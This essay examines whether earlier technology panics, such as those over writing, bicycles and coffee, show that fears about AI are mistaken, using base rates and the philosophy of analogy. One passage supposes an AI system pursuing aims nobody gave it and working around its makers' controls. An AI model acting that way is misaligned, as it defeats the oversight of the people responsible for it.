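# Do earlier technology panics tell us anything about AI?

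## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Many new technologies have alarmed people, and much of that alarm now looks silly. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, has raised fears about children, jobs, crime and human survival. People often reply that these fears are mistaken because many earlier ones were.

A typical specimen, online by July 2026, is dossier.today's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*. Its writer goes through nine technologies: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet together with social media. Each gets a line or two about what people feared. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, thought writing would hollow out memory; in the 1890s people warned cyclists of a disfiguring "bicycle face". The writer drew on Techlashed,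 an online timeline of such episodes that Andrew Maynard built at Arizona State University, largely with AI. Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each of the nine technologies met loud public fear when it was new.
2. None of them brought the ruin people feared. Each became ordinary, and people ended up better off.
3. AI now meets fear of the same sort.
4. AI resembles the nine technologies in whatever it was that made them turn out well.
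5. Therefore AI will probably turn out well too.

The writer never states step 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. This is an argument by analogy, which infers that two things alike in some known ways are alike in another. Here the known likeness is mostly that both things frightened people, and it isn't obvious why people's fear should tell anyone much about the technology. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reduces a similar argument, about old fears of coffee, to one harmless example and the conclusion that AI will be harmless too. He then replaces coffee with halibut and remarks that nobody would take that version seriously. (He also admits that a favourite example from his own side, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing nuclear chain reactions a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one, has much the same defect.) Nine cases are better than one, but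 they still don't explain why fear of a technology should tell us much about whether it is harmful.

Step 1 is true of the nine cases more or less by construction, since they come from a collection of panics. The wider claim is shakier. The venture capital firm a16z asserts that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and dossier.today similarly describes every transformative technology as arriving "wrapped in dread". In a New York Times essay of March 2026, which Currier quotes, Andrew Heisel reports finding no evidence of panic about the telephone after reviewing over 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone during its first 30 years. Cashmore's *Mediaphobia* nevertheless lists the telephone among major media panics, because some people saw women's use of it as a moral danger. Heisel and Cashmore can both be right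 about the facts, since they disagree about how much worry counts as a panic.

Step 2 depends heavily on what counts as "ruin". The writer observes that photography "did not end civilization", which is true, but a technology could do nearly any harm and still meet that standard. The writer also concedes that the old worries were "not nothing" and that new technology can be painful for people in the wrong position. One reader commented under the article that the last three items on the list are still destroying families and culture. That is only one comment, but it shows that step 2 is a contested judgement for the recent cases in a way that it isn't for the bicycle.

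### Three conclusions that need different evidence

People draw at least three conclusions from the record of old fears, often in the same article.

One claim is that AI is safe, or safe enough. Schlott (2026) makes it in the headline of *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which says history reminds us that technology "makes lives better, not worse". Supporting this claim requires showing what earlier technologies did to people over a long enough time, and then giving a reason to expect AI to work in the same way. Some scholars who study the history closely are wary of the second step. The economist Paul Krugman introduces *The Economics of Technological Change* (2026), his survey of two centuries of technology and work, with the caution that such an overview "can't tell us what will happen next", though it gives context for any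 forecast. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben warns that the past is often too different from the future to predict accurately what a new technology will do. She also thinks that each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people notice. Both views can hold if a new technology raises the same questions as earlier ones but the answers are different.

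A different conclusion is that warnings about AI deserve less trust because so many earlier warnings failed. Fortune (2026) carried a version of this argument, mainly about jobs, with the complaint that experts "have a long history of torturing us with predictions". Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the history of technology "littered with apocalyptic warnings". algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right*, sums up the attitude as extreme wariness towards anyone who cries "halt". This conclusion requires a count of earlier warnings, including the ones that came true.

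Even a very poor record of past alarms would prove less than people tend to assume. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new technology in ten does grave harm. If people raise the alarm about all ten, the chance that a technology they fear does grave harm is still one in ten. If they raise it about the harmful one and only three of the nine harmless ones, the chance rises to one in four. Indiscriminate panic can make an alarm useless as evidence, but an alarm would be reassuring only if people panicked more readily about harmless technologies than about harmful ones. So dossier.today may be right that a panic is no signal that something has gone terribly wrong, but it wouldn't follow that nothing has.

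A warning also usually comes with reasons, which can be good or bad however the public reacts. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is thoroughly sceptical about the modern appetite for predictions of doom, but it grants at the start that, although the number of failed predictions suggests a common social pattern, people should evaluate each prediction's reasoning separately.

The remaining conclusion is that public fear of AI will rise, peak and fade, because fear of earlier technologies did. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, describes a "predictable trajectory" in which fears decline as people become familiar with a technology and its benefits. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a much more guarded claim, that it would not be unprecedented if at least some current concerns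 about AI subsided in this way.

The evidence for a claim like that consists of opinion surveys and press coverage over many years, plus some explanation of why fear fades. Protzko and Schooler give part of that explanation in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*. In two studies with a total of 1,702 participants, they found that personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. But familiarity can also reduce fear of harmful things. Hardly anyone is afraid of cars as such any more, though cars still kill large numbers of people. Orben's account of how panics end is less flattering than ITIF's. She looks at radio, comic books, television, video games and social media, and concludes that evidence didn't calm the worry in any of these cases; society moved on to worrying about the next thing. If she is right, we can infer very little about whether a fear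 was justified from the fact that it faded.

History also has a modest use that requires no forecast about AI. In *AI has sparked anxiety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Hale and Raney (2026) look to earlier generations for ways to manage anxious feelings.

### Terms for sorting the cases

Orben defines technology panics as times when intense worry about a certain technology grips the general population. Her opening example is radio. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and reported that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben's definition usefully leaves open whether the worry was mistaken. Technology Liberation Front's *Ongoing Series* defines a "techno-panic" more narrowly, as a moral panic defined by an effort to control the technology. Sociologists use *moral panic* to mean a surge of public alarm,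 out of proportion to the harm, about a supposed threat to society's values. Calling fear of AI a moral panic at the outset therefore assumes that the fear is exaggerated.

A *false alarm* is a warning of harm that did not come and would not have come even if nobody had acted. "Bicycle face" is a fair example. A *missed warning* is a correct warning that people ignored or acted on too late. A British factory inspector described the damage from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. An *averted harm* is one that did not come because people acted on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. From 1987 on, governments agreed to cut and then end production of these gases, and severe worldwide ozone loss never occurred.

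An averted harm and a false alarm look alike in hindsight because in both cases the disaster didn't happen. A list of disasters that didn't happen will mix the two unless its compiler checks what people did after the warnings. The same problem arises with milder harms. In *Doomsaying about new technology helps make it better*, Markey-Towler (2018) argues that sharp criticism can make a technology more useful than it would otherwise have been. If so, some of the good outcomes in step 2 are partly due to the critics.

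Some cases are hard to classify. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and Orben recounts that his work was instrumental in creating restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression remained a major problem afterwards. I think this makes a false alarm likely, though it doesn't prove one.

Forecasts of war from the 1920s and 1930s are harder still to judge. Some people then wrongly predicted that the bombing of cities would destroy civilization. Palladium credits them with foreseeing what terror bombing would look like, but says they greatly overestimated its strategic effects.

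A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate what will happen. For dossier.today it is the nine technologies. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, and here the rate of ruin is zero in nine. Nine cases are too few to settle the question. If every new technology independently had a one-in-ten chance of causing ruin, there would still be about a 39% chance that none of the nine did. A longer list would narrow the range of plausible rates, provided the technologies on it are like AI in the ways that matter. The choice of class therefore matters most, because someone who picks industrial chemicals or weapons instead of home entertainment will get a different rate.

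### What people fear about AI

Much of the current argument concerns large language models. A *large language model* is an AI system that developers train to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a passage. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, and with further training it can converse, write code and solve problems. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. For instance, a coding agent can take a request in ordinary English, write a program, run it and correct its faults. *Advanced Technology Transitions*, from ASU's Future of Being Human, describes Maynard's timeline of panics as "vibe coded", which means that a person says in plain words what the software should do and leaves most of the code to the AI.

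"Fear of AI" covers several fears with different histories. The one with the longest history is the fear of harm to children and minds, that people will stop thinking for themselves or come to depend on a machine for company. People had similar fears about writing, novels, radio, comic books and television. The fear of lost jobs goes back to the textile machines of the Industrial Revolution, and economists can at least try to measure what happened to employment and wages.

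A separate worry is misuse, where AI helps people do deliberate harm, from fraud to weapons. Some of this is old wrongdoing done with better tools. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes this point about blackmail with deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images. For more serious misuse, the closer comparisons are explosives, aircraft and nuclear physics.

Another fear is that people will lose control of AI systems and, in the extreme case, that humans will go extinct. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, quotes a statement in which computer scientists and entrepreneurs called reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He sets it beside much older worries, beginning with Socrates on writing. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls a closer precedent, in which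 newspapers of the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" and warned of "the monster in control". *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, an essay by a historian of such fears, traces some earlier extinction panics to faulty or misinterpreted science. These precedents show that people have feared extinction on poor grounds before, but not whether the present grounds are poor.

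The nine technologies match this list unevenly. Most of them raised worries about minds, morals, privacy or leisure. For jobs, dossier.today relies on two further examples, the sewing machine and the automated teller machine. Its writer responds to fears that AI will lead to lost jobs, a culture full of machine-made "slop", and heavy use of electricity and water by data centers. The writer doesn't discuss deliberate misuse or loss of control, so the comparison gives little reason to revise these two gravest fears.

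Step 4 also raises a question about what AI is. Borella (2026), who sees the hallmarks of a moral panic in the present mood, calls AI "a sophisticated autocomplete engine". On that view AI does *pattern recognition*, meaning that it sorts or completes an input by matching it to regularities learned from earlier examples. It would then be a tool like the earlier ones, and comparing it with them would seem fairly natural. The opposing view is that intelligence itself is pattern recognition, so the description may be accurate without implying any limit on what AI could do. Much of that dispute is about *generalisation*, which means doing well on cases that differ from the examples learned. The answer matters more for some fears than for others. A program needn't be intelligent in any deep sense to take over a translator's work or draft a swindler's letters. The fear of losing control of a program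 is more serious if it can plan and act competently in situations its makers did not foresee.

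## The case that fear of AI is one more technology panic

Some people who hold this view still expect AI to be powerful or to do some harm. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made the remarks below, expects machines to surpass humans. The investor Marc Andreessen agrees that AI will make crime and terrorism easier. But both think the public alarm comes mostly from how people react to new technology, and that laws written in response to that alarm would do real damage.

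### What LeCun and Andreessen wrote

Critics like to cite LeCun for comparing AI with coffee, a remark he made in one line. He wrote "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society" above what appears to be another person's post, which promised the story of one more technology that had met a massive backlash. The surrounding posts in *Yann LeCun Tweets*, a collection of his posts, suggest that he wrote it in the last week of 2023. algon33 credits LeCun with the comparison but names Daniel Jeffries as the person who argued for it.

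So the post makes fun of alarm rather than arguing that AI must be safe because coffee was. In the same few days, LeCun posted similar things about jazz, free libraries and the typewriter. Beside a claim from 1955 that abolishing the typewriter would lessen the threat of war, he asked readers for their typewriter "P(doom)", the AI field's term for a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In another post he did state a general rule, that technologies which increase communication and knowledge "always cause opposition" from people and institutions who want control. But he also has reasons for not fearing AI that depend little on the history of panics, so refuting the coffee comparison would leave most of his case intact. One is that intelligence alone doesn't make anyone want to dominate others and succeed at it, since Einstein and Gödel were neither rich nor powerful.

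LeCun (2023) had already praised a talk in February 2023 about how the media and the public swing between hype and "the inevitable moral panics". The best-known early argument that fear of AI is a panic came on 6 June that year, when Andreessen published an essay on the site of his investment firm, a16z. Fortune (2023) put its length at nearly 7,000 words and noted that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in.

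Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, describes a moral panic as a "social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He concedes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and that the existence of a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. He objects that panic inflates concerns, some of them legitimate, which makes it harder to deal with the serious ones.

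He then takes up five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He rejects the fear of extinction mainly because of what he thinks AI is. Evolution has primed animals to fight for survival, he argues, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and no wish to kill anyone. This argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on history. Andreessen uses history to explain why so many people believe something he rejects on other grounds. That seems the most defensible use of it, since the record of old panics can help explain how a false fear became popular but can't show on its own that a fear is false.

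### The track record

Andreessen relies for his history on the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects alarmed reactions to new technology from old newspapers and magazines. He says its material makes the pattern "vividly clear". He adds that the present panic isn't even the first about AI, and links to the Archive's article on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, as the original "AI doomer".

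The best evidence of a pattern is how little the worries change. *They Built What?!* (Magid, 2024) looks at fears from the ancient reed pen to AI and finds people asking the same seven questions, which are whether the technology will endanger our children, harm our bodies, degrade our morals, end privacy, damage our minds, destroy our jobs or undermine our relationships. If people ask these questions about both a pen and a chatbot, the questions can't depend much on what the device does. The strong form of the track-record argument holds that because people are alarmed by nearly every new technology, their alarm is weak evidence about any one of them, and we should rely instead on how technologies have generally turned out. Dossier.today treats this as a bet and finds that the record heavily favors betting against the alarm.

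Commentators were still making the argument in late 2026. In a Cato commentary dated 13 November, Schlott grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, but still calls history "a helpful guide". A May opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) concedes more. It says the worry that AI will widen differences in wealth and opportunity is reasonable because progress has always brought such disparities. A reader could accept that history and still expect AI to hurt quite a lot of people.

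The Pessimists Archive can show that false alarms about technology are common, but its sample can't show what share of alarms are false. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Astral Codex Ten raises a similar objection.

Magid's account of his own career also shows errors in both directions. His first book on connected technology, in 1984, said nothing about safety, security or privacy. Ten years later he wrote a guide to children's online safety that concentrated on risks which turned out to be rare and missed others that mattered more. Enthusiasts have been wrong too. Magid quotes an 1858 book which said the telegraph would make it impossible for old hostilities between nations to continue. If failed predictions of harm are a reason to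 discount the next one, failed predictions of great benefit should count against Andreessen's forecast of a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love" for every child.

Andrew Maynard's Techlashed timeline supplied dossier.today with its examples, but the conclusion that fear of AI is one more false alarm is dossier.today's own. Maynard probably doesn't share it, although the evidence is indirect. Future of Being Human's *Responsible Innovation*, a page from his initiative at Arizona State University, says only that the site explores "moral panics" over the ages. Near that entry, the page lists an essay on what could go wrong when people remove the guardrails from AI and another on whether careless innovation turns creations into "monsters". Those would be odd essays to list there if he thought the worry would pass.

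### Why people would overrate the danger

Past alarms about technology have a poor record, and the usual explanation is psychological. On jobs, dossier.today describes destruction as "vivid and immediate" and creation as diffuse and slow. A clerk who loses her job to a machine knows what happened to her, but newspapers can't interview the people who will work in an industry that doesn't exist yet, and those people don't know that they are beneficiaries.

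Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, made a fuller version of this argument ten years before Andreessen's essay. His law-review article *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) attributes such panics to causes including generational differences, nostalgia, the fact that bad news sells, some intellectuals' disdain for popular taste, and special interests. His account therefore covers both the psychology of fear and who gains from it.

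There is some evidence that vivid cases mislead people about how common a harm is. Magid recalls claims that as many as 85% of young people had suffered cyberbullying, when the real figures at the time were mostly in single digits. After he wrote about this, a parent replied angrily, describing what her child had gone through. Magid doesn't doubt that it was horrific, but he argues that the severity of one case doesn't show how common such cases are.

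News coverage may do the same thing on a larger scale. In the TechCentral column listed under Kitson's name, Marie Boran cites a 1999 paper in which George Gaskell of the London School of Economics reported that public fear followed the volume of media coverage, not the underlying risk. A good coinage helps spread the fear, and Boran's rule of thumb is that the scarier the coinage, the less anyone checks the maths. "Frankenfood", which became a rallying word against genetically modified crops, began as a joke in an English professor's letter to a newspaper.

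I expect this bias to make people overrate AI risks that are easy to picture, such as killer robots, and underrate harms that are slow and diffuse. Magid's own examples show both effects. People dread well-publicised diseases but forget to wash their hands, and they worry about smartphones but do little about guns and cars. LeCun replied "Exactly" to a post complaining that hypothetical future harms from AI get too much attention compared with present ones. So the psychology seems to be a reason to shift some of the worry from one risk to another, but it's much less clear that it's a reason to worry less overall.

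### Who gains from alarm

Andreessen takes a version of the argument about interests from economists. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, many of the ban's sincere supporters were devout Christians who believed drink was ruining society. The ban also suited bootleggers, who made fortunes selling illegal liquor. Andreessen calls the two groups Baptists and Bootleggers. In AI, his Baptists sincerely believe the technology could end humanity. His Bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make more money if the government licenses a few large firms and shuts out start-ups and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify.

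He says the Bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, though he doesn't show that the act caused this. He adds that safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers earn a living from alarm. LeCun puts the point about large firms more rudely, calling AI doomers the "useful idiots" of the companies that keep their models closed. Outside AI, Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn described a "privacy panic cycle", which Magid summarises. They say politicians looking for votes, regulators looking for relevance and researchers looking for promotion often drive its rising phase.

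Some of this is surely true, but it applies to everyone in the dispute. Jacobs points out that Andreessen profits if governments leave AI alone, and LeCun's employer was giving its models away as open source. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offers as evidence of people "paid to attack AI" and found Stanford researchers who had identified many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Andreessen himself says that identifying the actors and attacking their motives isn't enough, and that their arguments need an answer on the merits.

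Boran admits that the latest and loudest alarms come from the people who build AI, and calls this "a genuinely new development worth watching". Readers who know the story of the Bootleggers will suspect these builders of wanting protection from competitors, but builders are also the people most likely to notice a real problem first. One way to tell which motive is at work is to look at the rules they ask for. A Bootlegger should want rules that his smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and resist rules that would slow his own most profitable work.

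### When people began to expect technological doom

Andreessen traces the fear that our creations will destroy us to the Greek myth of Prometheus, and then to *Frankenstein*. dossier.today appeals to two thousand years of consistent history. Boran writes that an overblown existential panic has come with new technology "throughout human history". Palladium's April 2026 essay is at least as sceptical of prophets as these three sources, but its account of the history differs from theirs.

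The Industrial Revolution, which began around the 1770s, did not lead large numbers of people to believe that technology was about to destroy civilization. Benjamin Franklin watched early balloons and saw that air power would transform war, but he hoped this might convince rulers of the folly of fighting. From around the 1860s, trains, mass production and electric light changed daily life in the cities, and ordinary people talked a good deal about progress without expecting it to end in ruin. The closest thing to such a fear was the "coal question", the worry that industrial civilization would collapse when the coal ran out. Intellectuals discussed it, but the public took almost no notice.

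This changed right after the First World War, when, according to Palladium, nearly every thinker and pundit in the West began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. Even *Man and Metals* (1932), T. A. Rickard's history of mining, warned of forces that civilization had created and could not curb.

Andreessen compares believers in AI risk to older Christian movements that awaited the end of the world. Palladium also sees a strong psychological similarity, but notes that those movements expected Christ to bring about a permanent utopia. Boran's own examples of existential panic are the electronic computers of the 1940s, the self-replicating "grey goo" of a book published in 1986, and the "Frankenfood" of 1992. These examples fit Palladium's dating better than her claim about all of human history.

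If Palladium is right, worries about memory, morals and work may well be perennial, but the mass expectation that technology will end civilization is only about a century old. The track-record argument then has only a few precedents for the most serious fear about AI, and Socrates' worry about writing and Victorian worries about bicycles are not among them. Palladium lists war with ever deadlier weapons, then nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. Civilization has survived all of these threats so far, though nuclear weapons and warming remain.

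People began to expect destruction after they had seen industrial weapons kill on an enormous scale, and they reasoned (correctly, Palladium says) that later weapons would be worse. So their alarm was a response to what the technology had done, unlike a question that people ask of every new gadget. The alarm also helped to create the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, which makes it harder to know what would have happened if nobody had worried. Because the cases are so few and so different, Palladium's concession that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning matters most.

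### What panic would cost

Writers who call fear of AI a technology panic warn most often that it will lead to bad laws. LeCun passed on a warning from Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates, that Sultan Selim I banned the printing press in 1515 out of fear and so brought about the decline of the Ottoman Empire. That seems too much to blame on one decree, particularly as the empire went on expanding for more than a century and a half. The more modest argument, that lawmakers in a hurry can ban something useful before anyone knows its uses, is more persuasive. Thierer prefers to let people adapt and to deal with harms as they appear.

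Fear of AI could also delay its benefits or prevent them altogether. Andreessen expects AI to speed up the discovery of medicines, raise productivity and improve almost anything people now do with their intelligence, so he counts delay as a harm and calls developing AI a moral obligation. If he is right about the benefits, people would tend to overlook the losses from delay, because a patient who dies for lack of an undiscovered drug doesn't know that the drug was possible.

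His other fear is that regulation would hand the industry to a protected cartel. He would let large companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, with no special protection for either, and would put no regulatory barriers on open source. He would rely on existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI to deal with misuse. He also says the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI. He may be right, but this is also an alarm about a new technology, and he doesn't treat it with the usual skepticism.

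Fear of AI might do some of its damage to the people who feel it. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that LeCun and François Chollet think predictions of doom persuade some people that catastrophe is inevitable. These people may then become anxious or depressed instead of looking for solutions.

### What the view predicts

Andreessen complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. It's fair to ask him for one too, and his essay makes several predictions, though mostly without dates.

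His clearest prediction is about work. He says that AI, if governments allow it to spread, may bring a boom with record growth in jobs and wages, and that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". His baseline is late 2019, when he says the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. A lasting fall in employment or pay in countries that adopted AI freely would count against him. He also expects competition to make the best AI cheap and available to everyone, because sellers want the largest possible market. That forecast would fail too if a few firms or governments kept the strongest systems to themselves for years, with no regulation forcing them to.

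On safety, the view implies that serious harm will come from people who use AI to commit recognisable crimes. Andreessen holds that AI has no goals of its own, so it would be evidence against his view if a system pursued an aim its makers and users never gave it, worked around their controls and did real damage. LeCun expects superhuman AI to arrive gradually and remain under human control. A sudden jump in ability, or a system that nobody could stop, would be evidence against his view.

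A few more years without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence that AI is safe than it looks. Someone might be evenly split between thinking that AI carries no risk of catastrophe and thinking that it carries a risk of 1% a year. After five years without a catastrophe, that person's confidence in the no-risk view should rise only from 50% to about 51%.

The remaining prediction is that public fear of AI will fade. In the last stage of the cycle Castro and McQuinn describe, fears deflate as a technology becomes commonplace, and people move on. Boran expects some columnist in the 2050s to look back on a "Great AI Panic" that died down long before. If that happens, she will have been right about public opinion, though not necessarily about the risk.

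## The case that past false alarms prove little about AI

When people bring up old panics to dismiss worries about AI, Scott Alexander usually replies that people have also worried about things that then happened, and asks why AI should be like the worries that didn't come true. He reports that this seems to surprise them every time. Still, in most of his essay on the coffee comparison, he tries to find a version of their argument that works.

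He starts with two general rules that coffee might illustrate, but neither explains why anyone would mention it. The first is that most technologies don't go wrong, but the same people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The second is that the world never ends, but those fears were about large numbers of deaths, not everyone dying, and mass death does happen, as it did in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A reader objected that nobody had foreseen these far enough ahead for them to count as long-range predictions, which seems fair.

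### Three ways to read the coffee comparison

Someone who cites the past fear of coffee may only be using it to show that a fear can be groundless, so fear of AI could be too. Hardly anyone denies this, since few people are completely certain that AI will be a disaster. The example needn't make a merely confident person less confident, either. Someone who expects to lose the lottery learns nothing from hearing about a past winner, because she already knew that somebody wins.

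Alexander admits that the story of Rutherford and Szilard has much the same defect. He got it from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI and tells the story to caution against being sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is impossible. Alexander's unkind summary of the argument is that at least one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. He asks readers to tell him when he argues like this again.

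The coffee example might instead remind people of other panics that came to nothing, such as the one over violent video games. But most people can also recall dangers that nobody took seriously enough, including tobacco, lead in gasoline and the opioid OxyContin. To draw a general rule from the false alarms, someone would have to count both kinds of case and show that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander places this task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". He sees the same problem with appeals to bias. If people tend to worry too much, we should discount their worries, but if they tend to ignore danger, we should give their worries more weight, and we can't tell which without the same count. He also admits that demanding such a count every time would eliminate more than 90% of ordinary discussion.

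Alexander's last reading treats the false alarm over coffee as one piece of evidence among many. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. That proves little alone, but any case for a Russian victory has to be built from such points. How strong the evidence is depends on how the speaker found it. If the speaker went looking for Russian strengths, the tanks show only that Russia is ahead in at least one of perhaps a hundred respects, which anyone could have guessed. They would be slight but real evidence if the speaker had compared the two countries in one respect chosen at random. Coffee would likewise be slight evidence if it came from a fair survey of everything people have feared. Even then, Alexander thinks, we know so much else about what makes things dangerous that one random case would hardly matter.

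One of his readers suggested a better version of the argument, borrowed from arguments about the young. If old people in every century complain about the young in the same words, the complaint is probably evidence about old people rather than about the young. Magid's finding that people ask the same seven questions about pens and chatbots supports a similar argument about technology. That argument may well be right, but it would only justify ignoring the alarm and wouldn't show that we are safe.

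### When an analogy has force

Some analogies do support their conclusions. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that the compound would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people proved him right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) collects cases like this one and reviews attempts to say what good analogies have in common.

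The usual terms for describing analogies come from John Maynard Keynes, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built her account of scientific analogies on them in the 1960s. The *positive analogy* is the features two things share, the *negative analogy* is their known differences, and the *neutral analogy* is whatever is true of the first thing and may or may not be true of the second. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, since otherwise it would already be settled and nobody would need to argue for it.

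For coffee and AI, the positive analogy is that both were new, both became daily habits for a great many people, and both alarmed some people in authority. The negative analogy includes the fact that coffee acts mainly on the person who drinks it. An AI system can affect people who never chose to use it, and its makers keep trying to increase what it can do. The neutral part contains the claim in dispute, that coffee did no great harm. (Even that is open to question, because the fear was partly about revolutionaries meeting in coffee houses, and they did.)

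We can't settle the matter by counting the likenesses and subtracting the differences, because most likenesses are irrelevant. For example, swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, and "has the same color as" follows the same logic as "has the same length as", but nobody concludes that lines of equal length gather in groups. Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the shared features and the one that we infer. She also required that no essential feature of the first case be missing from the second. Physicists long used the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid, but on her account it became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, isn't conserved.

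Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, thinks Hesse's causal condition is too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of his laboratory, and predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, but his argument was still good. Bartha instead requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the further feature. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it.

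The coffee argument fails because the similarity it relies on, public alarm, has no connection with coffee's safety. Coffee is fairly harmless because of what caffeine does to the body in the amounts people drink, and it would be just as harmless if nobody had ever objected to it. Russell's story has a similar problem, since chain reactions were possible because of how neutrons behave, regardless of Rutherford's opinion.

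A defender of the coffee argument could strengthen it by explaining why coffee turned out well. Perhaps it did because drinkers felt its effects within the hour and could stop if they disliked them. That explanation applies fairly well to someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, sees that the letters are bad and gives up. It applies poorly to a translator whose clients have switched to AI, because she can't undo their choice by not using AI herself. When the fear is of losing control of AI, whether people could stop is itself in dispute. The strengthened argument therefore offers some reassurance about a few of the fears but hardly any about the gravest ones.

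Even a good analogy may only show that an idea deserves a test. Franklin's own conclusion was "Let the experiment be made."

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course for experienced officials on the uses of history, had a rougher method for people without time for philosophical analysis. According to Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, they first separated what is known about a problem from what is unclear and what is presumed, then listed the likenesses and differences between the present case and the past one. According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, May had students write the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draw a line down the middle, and list similarities in one column and differences in the other. He advised anyone who couldn't find at least three entries for each column to consult a historian.

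Coffee and AI pass that test easily, so the method can't replace Bartha's conditions. It is more useful for showing what people presume. Someone who cites coffee presumes two things that aren't known: that the fear of AI has the same causes as the fear of coffee, and that people will notice any harm in time to deal with it.

In one of Neustadt and May's own cases, an analogy caused too much alarm. In 1976 American officials feared that a swine flu outbreak would repeat the pandemic of 1918. History News Network's *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't* recounts how President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate the whole country against a virus that never caused the feared pandemic. The government stopped after two months, following reports that 500 recipients had developed a paralyzing nerve disease and that more than 30 of them had died. At a meeting before the decision, a doctor named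 Russell Alexander had asked what new information would change the group's mind, such as where or when outbreaks occurred. He never got an answer. Neustadt and May thought it was the right question, because answering it requires people to say how they think the past case works. People who cite coffee could likewise be asked what they would have to learn about AI before they agreed that coffee was the wrong comparison.

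### What a high rate of false alarms shows

Sometimes a feature that two things share counts against the conclusion of an analogy between them. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. But cold makes life harder, so the ancient, warmer Mars is a better candidate than today's Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica. Public alarm could work the same way when AI is compared with coffee. If people are even slightly more likely to fear dangerous technologies than safe ones, the alarm that AI shares with coffee is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

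Past alarms about technology may prove little about AI even if most of them were false. Suppose that 100 new technologies appear and 10 are dangerous. People raise the alarm over 8 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the 90 safe ones, so 45 of the 53 alarms are false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Of the 53 alarms, 45 are false, or 85%. Even so, an alarm is evidence of danger, because people raise one for 80% of the dangerous technologies and only 50% of the safe ones. Before hearing anything about a given technology, we would put its chance of being dangerous at 10 in 100. After an alarm, the chance rises to 8 in 53, about 15%. If nobody raises an alarm, it falls to 2 in 47, about 4%. The number of false alarms is large mainly because there are so many safe technologies.

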